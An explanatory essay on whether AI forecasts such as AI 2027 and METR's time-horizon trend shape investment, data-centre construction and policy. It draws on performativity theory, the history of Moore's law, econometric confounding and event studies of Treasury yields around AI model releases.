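# Do AI forecasts drive investment, data-centre construction and policy? The evidence

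## The claim that forecasts shape what they predict

AI forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, how quickly it will improve and what it will cost. Research groups, prediction websites, banks and company chiefs all publish them. Critics often dispute their accuracy. Some also argue that the forecasts help to bring about the future they describe, because investors, companies and governments act on them. Social scientists call this performativity, meaning that a statement or model changes the thing it describes.

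Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has made a version of the charge about a single document. AI 2027, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario, meaning a narrative of how events might unfold. In it, AI systems take over AI research and pass human ability before the end of 2027. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that the United States had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea with no sound analysis behind it, and that the economy was being rebuilt around a myth. His occasion was that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his expected date back. (The postponement did not last: the AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts again.)

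As evidence, Marcus cites Vice President Vance's mention of the scenario, podcasts that he thinks the White House follows, and similarities between the scenario's talking points and Washington's. These show attention and resemblance, but he names no budget line, statute or building that would have been different if nobody had written AI 2027. His charge is also unusual because he thinks the forecast is false and will stay false. People can evidently act on a forecast at great expense without making it come true, so "forecasts shape the future" covers several claims that need different evidence.

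### From bank runs to option prices

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a forecast that comes true because people acted on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) gave the example of an imaginary bank that was solvent in 1932 but failed because a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money. Astronomical predictions, such as that of the return of Halley's comet, do not affect what they predict. Merton applied the term only to prophecies that were false at the outset, and he warned that the prophet would later cite events as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he used the term "suicidal prophecy" for the opposite case, a forecast that fails because it changes people's behaviour.

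Merton could stipulate that the bank in his example was solvent, but anyone studying a real case cannot. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, therefore centres the definition on whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else. Suppose a teacher thinks highly of a student and the student does well. The teacher's opinion may have led to better teaching and so better marks, in which case a low opinion would have led to worse ones. Or the student may simply have been able, and the opinion made no difference. The two cases look the same to the people involved, who usually assume that the belief followed reality. When the belief actually caused the outcome, that assumption is a mistake, and Biggs makes the mistake part of the definition. Investors who are optimistic about AI could likewise be producing the progress or only observing it.

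A separate line of research, the sociology of expectations, studies how promises about an unproven technology attract money and allies before it works. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, thought promises mattered most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet demonstrate its value but it still needs funding. Harro van Lente, who helped found the field and co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), described how a promise becomes a requirement: once enough people share it, those who made it must deliver, and those who doubt it fear being left out. The Expectations Network, in *About the network*, calls expectations "fundamentally decisive" for a technology's fortunes and adds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual outcome. Together, these two statements imply that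 expectations are better at attracting money than at producing results.

The word "performativity" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that saying "I apologize" makes an apology rather than reporting one. In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics. He argued that economics shapes the economy instead of observing it. Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, then looked for a case he could check and chose the pricing of options. Options are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price by a set date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton) published the standard formula for pricing them in 1973.

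In a chapter of *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007), MacKenzie reports that on the day the Chicago options exchange opened in April 1973, one securities firm found options trading at perhaps 30 to 40 percent above the values given by the Black-Scholes formula. Black sold traders printed sheets of the formula's prices, which they could use to sell options trading above those prices and buy options trading below them. This pushed prices towards the formula. In data from 1976 to 1978, the typical deviation was about 2 percent, on a test designed to avoid guessing at future volatility. MacKenzie grants that the evidence for cause and effect is circumstantial. But he also describes how competition extended the formula's influence to people who did not accept it, which matters a good deal for AI. Sellers who thought the formula's prices were too low had to match them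 anyway or lose business to people who believed in it.

### Four grades of performativity

MacKenzie sorted such cases into grades. The lowest, generic performativity, requires only that people use a theory or model in practice, whether or not doing so has any effect. For example, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used experts' shortened AI timelines in *Beyond the AI Hype* as one reason to tell policymakers that their present decisions carry unusual weight.

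Effective performativity requires that using a forecast changes what happens. If a forecast persuaded a cloud company's board to order chips a year earlier than planned, that would qualify, whether or not the forecast later proved right.

Barnesian performativity, which MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, is the grade closest to Merton's idea. It occurs when using a model makes the world more like the model. A forecast that AI will automate research by 2028 would be Barnesian if it led investors to fund larger data centres and the extra computing power brought automated research in 2028 instead of 2031.

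Counterperformativity occurs when a forecast makes the outcome it predicts less likely. For example, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI might alarm governments into restrictions that prevent the loss, a result its writers would presumably welcome.

Healy (2006), in *Mackenzie's Engine*, objected that the scheme's bottom grade sets the bar too low to be interesting, since markets already consist of people acting on ideas. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, finds the border between generic and effective unclear because the participants are part of the process, so if they switch to a new model the process has already changed. For AI forecasts, the practical answer is to draw the border at whether the forecast changed a decision. If a minister only quotes a forecast date, the use is generic, and it becomes effective when the minister signs something different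 because of the forecast.

Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, called counterperformativity an ad hoc label that rescues the theory of performativity whenever a prediction fails. If success shows that a forecast made itself true and failure shows that it undid itself, no result could count against the theory. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, meets much of this objection with a narrower definition, which requires that the use of a model itself create the events that contradict it. By that standard, a missed AI date counts as counterperformative only if someone identifies the reaction to the forecast that caused the miss.

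### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmap

Moore's law is the best-known earlier example of a forecast that steered a technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*, his article began as an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to design their computers around the most advanced chips. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, treats the law as a tool that Moore designed to sell chips and outcompete rivals. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other firms developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his associates promoted the schedule to everyone.

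Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, suggests that chip makers kept to the timetable through the 1980s because each expected its competitors to do so. A firm without competitors would probably have found a different schedule more profitable. From 1992 the American industry made the expectation explicit in a national roadmap, in which chip makers and their suppliers set out which technologies the next generations of chips would need and by when. This gave equipment makers a reason to spend money on research and a date by which the results would be needed.

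But the industry sometimes moved faster than its roadmaps. The 1994 edition kept the customary three years between generations of manufacturing technology, but the next generation arrived a year early. The 1997 edition then adopted a two-year interval for the generation after that. The 1999 edition called for a return to a slower cycle, but the industry again introduced the following generation after two years. Korean and Taiwanese firms were adding competitive pressure throughout this period. Flamm concludes that it may be impossible to separate the effect of the coordination from the effect of merely announcing targets that suppliers found credible.

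The case is weaker still for the earlier decades. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) showed that the "law" was a succession of different laws. Moore changed the doubling time to two years in 1975, and later told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". His graph of steady progress had a gap from 1965 to 1968, when no product came close to the line. According to Mollick, Japan's entry into memory chips enforced the pace. When most American makers ran late with the 64K generation, Japanese firms beat them to market by almost two years and took over the market. Before there was foreign competition, the whole generation would have been late.

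Moore came to think that his law "almost drove" the industry, according to a remark quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. The evidence supports this claim for the 1990s, when firms and suppliers had agreed on dates and could plan investment around them, but not for 1965 or 1975. AI companies have the rivalry that Flamm describes, but no AI forecast has had a comparable group of suppliers working to its dates.

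### Who forecasts AI, and what they forecast

Trend data are series of measurements that predict when something will happen only if someone extrapolates them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can finish by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks trends such as the computing power used to train models.

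Timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools its users' estimates, and academics survey researchers on similar questions. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

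Scenarios are forecasts told as stories, and two of them dominate the argument about influence. AI 2027 follows a fictional American company whose AI agents program well enough to automate its research. Progress accelerates and China steals a model. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills humanity, and one in which the company slows down and keeps control. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, as wanting it to be concrete enough that readers would object and write their own. In a comment, the AI Futures Project ranked being correct as its top priority and targeting powerful groups as "maybe third", though it confirmed that it talks with people in government.

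*Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, includes a scenario. Aschenbrenner extends trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AI could match human researchers by 2027 and far surpass them soon afterwards, and he expects the US government to take charge. He also forecasts investment, predicting single computing clusters that cost a trillion dollars by about 2030. Scenarios do not always describe a boom. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a path on which private funding dries up.

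Executives who make predictions have inside knowledge and control a budget. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In *Performativity*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to loose talk of performativity and separates statements that constitute a fact from statements that cause one. A chief executive who "predicts" what the company will spend next year is partly announcing a plan, so the spending that follows is not evidence that forecasts shape what they predict.

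Commercial market forecasts, from consultancies, banks and research firms such as McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and IDC, estimate spending, chip sales or demand for data centres. They get far less publicity, but they come in dollars and megawatts, which a planning department can put straight into a spreadsheet. MacKenzie's account of options traders suggests that this ease of use matters a lot. The option formula succeeded partly because it was available on sheets of paper that people could carry onto the trading floor.

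### Five links and three strengths of claim

For any of these to shape events, someone must publish the forecast, people with power must notice it, believe it and act on it, and their action must be enough to change the outcome. Any step can fail. Moore said his 1975 revision went largely unnoticed. Chip makers knew the 1999 roadmap well, because they had helped write it, but they did not follow it.

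People can act on a forecast without believing it. An executive may think a forecast of 2027 is absurd and still buy chips for fear that competitors take it seriously. Chip makers and option sellers behaved in much the same way.

The final link is easier to establish for a forecast of spending than for a forecast of ability, because enough believers can make the first come true by spending, while the second requires the machines to work. Biggs's example of an investment bubble shows that money alone can make a belief true for a time. New money pays the early investors, the payments seem to confirm the promise of high returns, and the belief remains true until the inflow stops, even if there is no productive asset, as in Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston. Data centres that companies built because of AI 2027 would not make AI 2027 true unless the added computing power also brought automated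 research forward to the date in the story.

The weak claim is that people with power cite forecasts. A quotation is enough to prove this, and Marcus's evidence does so. The middle claim, which Marcus asserts, is that forecasts changed decisions. Supporting it requires some reason to think the same people would otherwise have chosen differently. The strong claim is that forecasts made themselves true. Supporting it requires evidence for every link between forecast and outcome, including evidence that the outcome moved towards the forecast because of what people did. Marcus rejects this claim, at least for AI 2027.

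Most of the dispute concerns the middle claim. On that claim, MacKenzie and colleagues caution that when an appeal to economics seems to have succeeded, one must ask whether the appeal or some other factor produced the result. With AI, the obvious other factor is new information about what the systems can do, which reaches forecasters and investors at about the same time.

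## Why forecast influence is hard to separate from news about AI itself

Early in 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could finish much longer programming tasks than its predecessor. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues cited the new model's results and the sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

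Suppose a cloud company doubled its chip order that May. Its directors might have read the new forecast, but they had probably also tried the tool or seen what their customers were paying for it. Forecasts and chip orders would have moved together even if the forecast had not influenced the directors.

Forecasts often change soon after news about AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee found that their own forecasts of programming ability looked "much too conservative" about a month after making them. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 model releases and found that both Metaculus users' expected date for general AI and US government bond yields moved around the releases. But whether the expected date moved earlier or later did not consistently explain the movements in yields. If forecasts had been driving the bond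 market, the direction of the change should have helped explain them, although the data are too noisy to rule out a modest effect.

Four causal arrows connect the news, the forecasts and the decisions:

- Capability news → decision: a company tries a new model, finds it useful and orders chips to run it.
- Capability news → forecast: forecasters see the same model and bring their dates forward.
- Forecast → decision: a board reads the new date and orders more chips than it otherwise would have. This is the arrow in dispute.
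- Decision → forecast: forecasters see the larger orders and expect faster progress.

### How large the error can be

A small model of the first three arrows shows how badly a simple comparison can mislead. Let D be a company's spending in billions of dollars, C the amount of capability news, and F the number of years by which forecasters have brought their date forward. Then

D = aC + bF + u

F = gC + v

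Here a is the direct effect of news on spending, b is the disputed effect of the forecast on spending, and g is how much forecasters respond to news. The term u covers other influences on spending, such as interest rates. The term v covers everything in the forecast that does not come from capability news, including changes of method, mistakes and the forecaster's temperament. We assume for now that C, u and v are unrelated.

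An analyst with no data on C can only plot spending against forecasts and fit a line. The slope of that line is Cov(D,F)/Var(F), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together and the variance, Var, measures how much one quantity varies. Substituting the first equation for D gives

Cov(D,F) = a·Cov(C,F) + b·Var(F)

and dividing by Var(F) gives

slope = b + a·Cov(C,F)/Var(F).

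The second term is the bias. It is zero only if news has no direct effect on spending or forecasts don't depend on the news, and neither is plausible.

Suppose a = 8, b = 2, g = 1, Var(C) = 1 and Var(v) = 0.25. From the second equation, Cov(C,F) = g·Var(C) = 1 and Var(F) = g²·Var(C) + Var(v) = 1.25. The bias is 8 × 1/1.25 = 6.4, so the slope is 8.4. The analyst would report that bringing the forecast forward by a year adds $8.4 billion of spending, when the true figure is $2 billion. If forecasts had no effect, the analyst would still find $6.4 billion. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

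Including a measure of capability news in the comparison reduces the bias, but only a perfect measure would recover the true value of 2. If the measure of C contains independent random error with a variance of 0.25, the estimate falls from 8.4 to about 5.6, still nearly three times the true value. Measures of AI ability do contain a lot of error. METR's "time horizon" measures task length at a 50% success rate, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that its uncertainty is often a factor of two in both directions.

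### Spending plans as an input to forecasts

The fourth arrow, from decisions to forecasts, is reverse causation, and some forecasters include it in their equations. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that computing power, more than researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. On that assumption, and given steady past trends, halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth of the time horizon. They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, which slows from about 2028. The forecast date for AI to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

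In that calculation, a company's budget moved a forecast by four years. If OpenAI raised its budget, the forecast date would move earlier, and someone comparing budgets with forecasts could easily conclude that the forecast had encouraged the spending.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have the same feature. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extrapolates AI company revenue as one of three ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Revenue depends on other companies' decisions to buy AI, which forecasts may have encouraged. Brendan Halstead, who worked on the update, noted that its input data dated from December and that his expectations for AI capital expenditure had risen since.

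A forecast that comes before spending did not necessarily cause it, because companies announce spending plans years before they spend the money. A 2025 forecast that uses a company's plan for 2028 will appear three years before the spending it seems to have caused.

### Citation, fame and inside knowledge

Strategic citation is the use of a forecast to justify a decision already made. A board may decide to build a data centre for commercial reasons, and its communications staff may later add a forecast to the announcement. Forecasts vary so widely that a suitable one is easy to find. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mentions company staff who expect general AI in 2027 or 2028, prediction markets that pointed to 2030, and a survey of academics whose median was 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. A government can cite the company staff to justify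 acting now or the academic survey to justify waiting.

A citation added for show can still have an effect, for instance by persuading a doubtful finance director. Some decision-makers may also leave out a forecast that did influence them, because a scenario about human extinction would seem out of place in a budget request. Whether people reconsider their plans when a forecast changes is therefore a better test of its influence than whether they cite it. An official who relied on a 2027 date should reconsider when the forecaster moves it to 2032, while one who only needed a quotation will keep the plan and quote something else.

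A study that includes only the forecasts people remember from a boom will find that forecasts come before booms, whether or not they helped cause them. People still discuss the AI 2027 scenario partly because events have stayed fairly close to it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. People rarely discuss the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010, or ask how much investment followed the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a median of 2050.

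Forecasts also appear close together and share sources. METR's time-horizon trend and AI 2027 came out within weeks of each other, so an investor who changed course in May 2025 could have been responding to either. Forecasters don't work independently. In the August 2026 update, Kokotajlo partly deferred to two other researchers, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, on how fast AI's contribution to programming was growing. This overlap is a serious difficulty for Marcus's charge, which concerns one document, but it doesn't matter much for the claim that forecasts in general affect spending.

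Private information may be the hardest of these problems to fix. People inside AI companies see models months before the public does, and some of them talk to forecasters. The AI Futures Project gave a little weight in April 2026 to private conversations with company researchers, and in August it used an internal survey in which Anthropic staff estimated how much AI sped up their work. The same inside knowledge could lead Anthropic to order more chips. In the model, u and v are then correlated, which adds Cov(u,v)/Var(F) to the bias, and controlling for every public model release would not remove it. The forecast would come out before both the release and the chip order, so it would look like the cause of the order.

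### What economists learned from the Federal Reserve

Monetary economists have worked on a very similar problem for decades. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changes interest rates in response to the economy, so comparing rates with later growth mixes the effect of the rates with the effect of whatever prompted the change. *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2013) used only the unexpected movement in interest rates during the 30 minutes around each scheduled announcement. Markets had already reacted to anything public before then, so older news could not confound the results.

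Nakamura and Steinsson found that private forecasters raised their predictions of economic growth after an unexpected rise in interest rates, although higher borrowing costs ought to reduce growth. They attributed this to an "information effect", in which people inferred from the rise that the Fed thought the economy was stronger than they had believed. They estimated that about two thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates came from changed beliefs about the economy and only a third from tighter policy.

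An AI forecast can have both kinds of effect. Readers may respond to the forecaster's date, or to evidence in the report that they would otherwise have found elsewhere. Nakamura and Steinsson argue that the right comparison is with a world in which the underlying facts are the same but people learn them later. In their model, most of the extra growth would have happened without the announcement. Likewise, if a board decides in March to build a data centre because of a forecast, but would have made the same decision in September after the next model release, the forecast's effect is to bring the decision forward by six months. Those six months could still be worth a lot to a company racing its competitors.

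Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, gave a simpler account of the odd result. The growth forecasts came from a monthly survey, so their changes covered a whole month rather than 30 minutes. Public news during the month, such as the employment report, could have influenced both the forecasters and the Fed. The eight most influential data points fitted this account. Four came from months when the economy was clearly weakening, such as September 2007, and four from months when it was strengthening. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for the news, the relationship changed sign and agreed with standard theory. They also surveyed the 52 forecasters on the panel, who generally said they either did not revise their forecasts after Fed announcements or revised them in the conventional direction.

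Their criticism applies directly to AI, where a forecast revision and an investment decision in the same month may both follow from a model release. A narrow window helps only if the analyst can measure the outcome inside it. Analysts can do this for share prices, but companies negotiate data-centre contracts over months. Nakamura and Steinsson could not directly estimate the effect on later economic output either, because the surprises they studied were small, typically about 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and too much else affects output. The Fed also announces its decisions on a timetable, whereas AI news leaks. Björkegren notes that information about GPT-5's abilities had been coming out gradually for months before its release.

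### Designs that could isolate the effect

A researcher can estimate b only if forecasts sometimes move for reasons unrelated to capability news (v in the model). If v is always zero, forecasts move only with capability news, and the slope in the worked example becomes 10. A direct effect of 10 and a forecast effect of 0 would then fit the data exactly as well as a direct effect of 0 and a forecast effect of 10.

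*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proved a general version of this. In one of its examples, a lender uses predictions of default to set interest rates, which then affect whether people default. If the lender computes each prediction by a fixed rule from the applicant's details, the effect of the prediction cannot in general be separated from the effect of the details using the lender's records. The two can be separated if the predictions contain some randomness, if they fall into distinct categories with a cut-off between them, or if the lender's data measure the applicant's real circumstances with an error whose structure is known. Each of these conditions has a counterpart for AI forecasts.

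Forecasters sometimes revise their dates without any change in AI. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its date for full coding automation about three to five years later, and said that better modelling accounted for more of the change than new evidence did. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tested 14 existing models on a larger set of tasks. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 without a new model. A commentary, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, treated the faster pace as the release's most relevant news. About five weeks after the release, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

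If spending moved after one of these revisions, a new AI system could not be the reason. This test requires a revision that has a known date, is large enough for decision-makers to notice, and was published when little else was happening. METR's correction was small compared with the uncertainty in its estimates. The December revision was large, but it was not purely a change of method. Forecasters also soon combine such changes with news about AI itself. For example, the AI Futures Project adopted METR's new trend in the same April update that included results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

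Measurement error offers a related way to separate the influence of forecasts from that of news about AI. METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded publicly available tasks. The choice of tasks makes no difference to a company that uses the model every day, but it could shift a forecast. A researcher could use this difference by estimating how much of METR's figure is noise, provided that companies judge the model by using it and do not react to METR's figure directly.

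Some forecasts enter a formula, as electricity load forecasts do in grid planning, so researchers can work out how a change in the forecast changes the plan. If the formula has a cut-off, they can compare cases just above and just below it, where news about AI capabilities should be nearly the same. This works only if planners follow the formula and cannot adjust the forecast to cross the cut-off. Even then, the comparison measures only the effect on the plan, because a developer might have built the same power station anyway.

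Researchers can separate a forecast's influence from that of news about AI by randomly choosing who sees the forecast, so that the news affects both groups equally. The participants must not already know the forecast, and their choices should resemble real decisions. The experiment will miss any effect that works through rivals, as when a company ignores the forecast but copies a competitor that believed it.

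Internal documents can show what a board or ministry considered before it decided. The most useful file would contain a draft of the decision dated before the forecast, a different draft from after it, and a reason for the change. A memo that merely mentions the forecast doesn't prove that it changed the decision, because staff sometimes write internal papers to justify conclusions their superiors have already reached. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that their methods depend on someone having recorded the predictions when the data were collected. For AI, this would require a record of which forecast each decision-maker saw and when, which few organisations have a reason to keep.

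Comparing people who read a forecast with people who didn't is the easiest way to study its influence, but usually the weakest. People who finish a long scenario about superintelligence probably took AI seriously before they opened it. The comparison becomes informative when people were exposed to the scenario by chance, for example if one official's briefing pack included it and a colleague's did not. Otherwise, the researcher needs records of what both groups believed and did beforehand.

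### Whether news means anything without a forecast

One reply is that the separation is artificial, because people understand capability news through forecasts. Late in 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Few ministers would know how to act on that estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and concluded that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Comparison with the scenario turned a ratio into a date, and could do so even for readers who thought the scenario's original date was wrong.

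The reply is right that the effects may not simply add together. If news matters more to people who have a forecast in mind, the first equation needs another term, kCF, and the effect of the forecast becomes b + kC. The forecast then has a larger effect when there is more news, and no fixed share of the spending can be attributed to the forecast or to the news. But researchers can still test whether the forecast has an influence by holding the news constant and changing the forecast. For example, they could give METR's estimate to two groups of officials, add the comparison with AI 2027 for only one group, and see whether the groups make different choices.

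Not everyone needs a forecast to interpret news about AI. Companies that paid for Claude Code could judge from their own work whether it was worth the money. Governments deciding what to do about systems that nobody has built yet have no such experience, so forecasts can influence them more.

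## Market reactions to new AI models

Share prices and bond yields change within minutes of news and leave a public record, so economists have used event studies to measure how they move around AI model releases. An event study tests whether prices moved unusually around the date when information arrived.

### How an event study works

The researcher first chooses the date, usually the day the company announced the model, or the next trading day if markets were closed.

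The next step is to work out how the share normally behaves, using an earlier period known as the estimation window. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each release. Stopping 30 days short keeps rumours about the release out of the "normal" period. A regression on these data shows how sensitive the share is to the market and, in many studies, to its industry:

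expected return = α + β × market return + γ × industry return

Here α is the share's average drift, β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and γ is how far it usually moves when the industry moves by 1%.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. Suppose a share has no drift and usually moves 1.5% for every 1% the market moves, and the researcher leaves out the industry term. If the market rises by 0.4% on the day of the release, the expected return is 0.6%. If the share rises by 2.6%, the abnormal return is 2%.

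Researchers add up abnormal returns over an event window, which may run from the day before a model's release to the day after, or last several weeks. A longer window captures leaks and slow reactions that a short one misses, but it also includes the effects of more unrelated news.

Any single release may coincide with a jobs report or a war, so researchers average over many releases and then use a permutation test to check whether chance could have produced the result. The test repeats the calculation on random dates. Suppose bond yields fell by an average of 10 basis points around 30 releases. The researcher draws 30 random dates, calculates the average change around them, and does this 5,000 times. If 50 of the 5,000 draws show a fall at least as large as the real one, chance would produce such a fall about 1% of the time. Researchers usually double that figure, because they would have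 been just as interested in a rise. The test is valid only if the timing of releases is unrelated to anything else that moves yields.

### Leaks, overlaps and contaminated benchmarks

Few AI releases are complete surprises. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and bets on when GPT-5 would appear began to shift four days before its release. If investors react before the period a study measures, the study will underestimate the effect of the news.

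Releases also come so close together that the windows around them overlap. For example, 20 February 2025 was two trading days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all released models in the previous three weeks. A simple average would count any change in yields that day once for each release.

The benchmark can also mislead when news about one company moves its rivals' shares, as Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) show in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. All three work at the Brattle Group, a consultancy whose economists prepare event studies for lawsuits. In July 2020 Intel disclosed long delays to its next generation of chip manufacturing. Its shares fell sharply, while those of its competitor AMD rose by about 17%. If AMD made up a tenth of the industry index, its rise alone would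 have lifted the index by 1.7%. A researcher who expected Intel to move one for one with the index would have set Intel's expected return 1.7 percentage points too high and overstated the damage from the announcement by the same amount.

Comparing a company's shares with an index that includes its rivals can also understate the effect of news, if the rivals' shares move in the same direction. In June 2021 American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar one, rose along with Biogen's. Eli Lilly's gain would have raised an index that included it, making the approval look less valuable to Biogen than it was.

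AI news can affect several competing companies at once. When Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer all fell. Comparing one publisher's shares with an index of the others would have shown very little loss, because the index would have fallen too. Johannesson and colleagues suggest removing affected companies from the index, using only the wider market as a benchmark, or looking at price movements within the day. The wider market is also a less reliable benchmark if the news affects many industries at once.

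### Bond yields around 30 releases

Government bonds avoid some of these difficulties. A share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently. The payments on a US Treasury bond are fixed, so its price mainly reflects how investors value future money. The bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys and holds it, falls when its price rises.

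Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue from economic theory that people who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save. With fewer people willing to lend, interest rates after inflation should rise. The three also suggested that anyone who expected transformative AI and thought interest rates did not yet reflect it could profit by betting on higher rates.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how Treasury yields moved around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates of releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these four laboratories because their models ranked most consistently near the top of a public leaderboard. Average Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower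 about six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is consistent with leaks.

The overlap between windows was severe. Counting 30 trading days on each side of every release gives 1,830 days in all, in a period with only about 800 trading days. Andrews and Farboodi handled this with a regression method that they took from Björkegren's study:

Δy(t) = sum of α(j) over every release whose window includes day t + ε(t)

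Here Δy(t) is the change in a yield on day t, j is the number of trading days from a release to day t (negative before the release), and α(j) is the typical change on that day relative to a release. On 20 February 2025, the equation includes α(−2) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and α(−5) for GPT-4.5, plus a term for each other nearby release. The term ε(t) covers all other news. Adding up the α values from the start of the window gives the cumulative effect of a typical release. The method assumes that the effects of neighbouring releases add together. It also assumes that all releases have similar effects, which is a strong assumption when the list includes both GPT-4 and Grok 1.5.

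Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates within each calendar year for their permutation test, so that each random set had as many dates in 2025 as the real one. That test is unreliable if laboratories time their releases in response to one another, so they ran a second test that kept the real pattern of release dates and shifted the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days.

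On Metaculus, more than 1,900 people have estimated when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test and robotic tasks. To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi compared the median date 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives the probability of yield changes this large if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

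| Releases | Days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the AI date moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 where the AI date moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the AI date moved later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 where the AI date moved later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Economists usually treat p-values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, there is good evidence of a fall around releases that brought the AI date forward, at least in the shorter window, and no evidence of an effect around other releases. The shifted-yield test is weaker partly because it needs 199 days of data after each release, so it excludes every release after early July 2025.

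A finding that is significant in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi came closer to testing this by ranking the releases by how far the AI date moved and by how far yields moved. For long-term bonds, the two rankings agreed fairly well in the shorter window, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. In the longer window the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.25 and were no longer significant. Even the stronger result is somewhat overstated, because the ranking treats a Google release on 30 January 2025 and an OpenAI release the next day as separate pieces of evidence, although the windows around them contain almost the same days.

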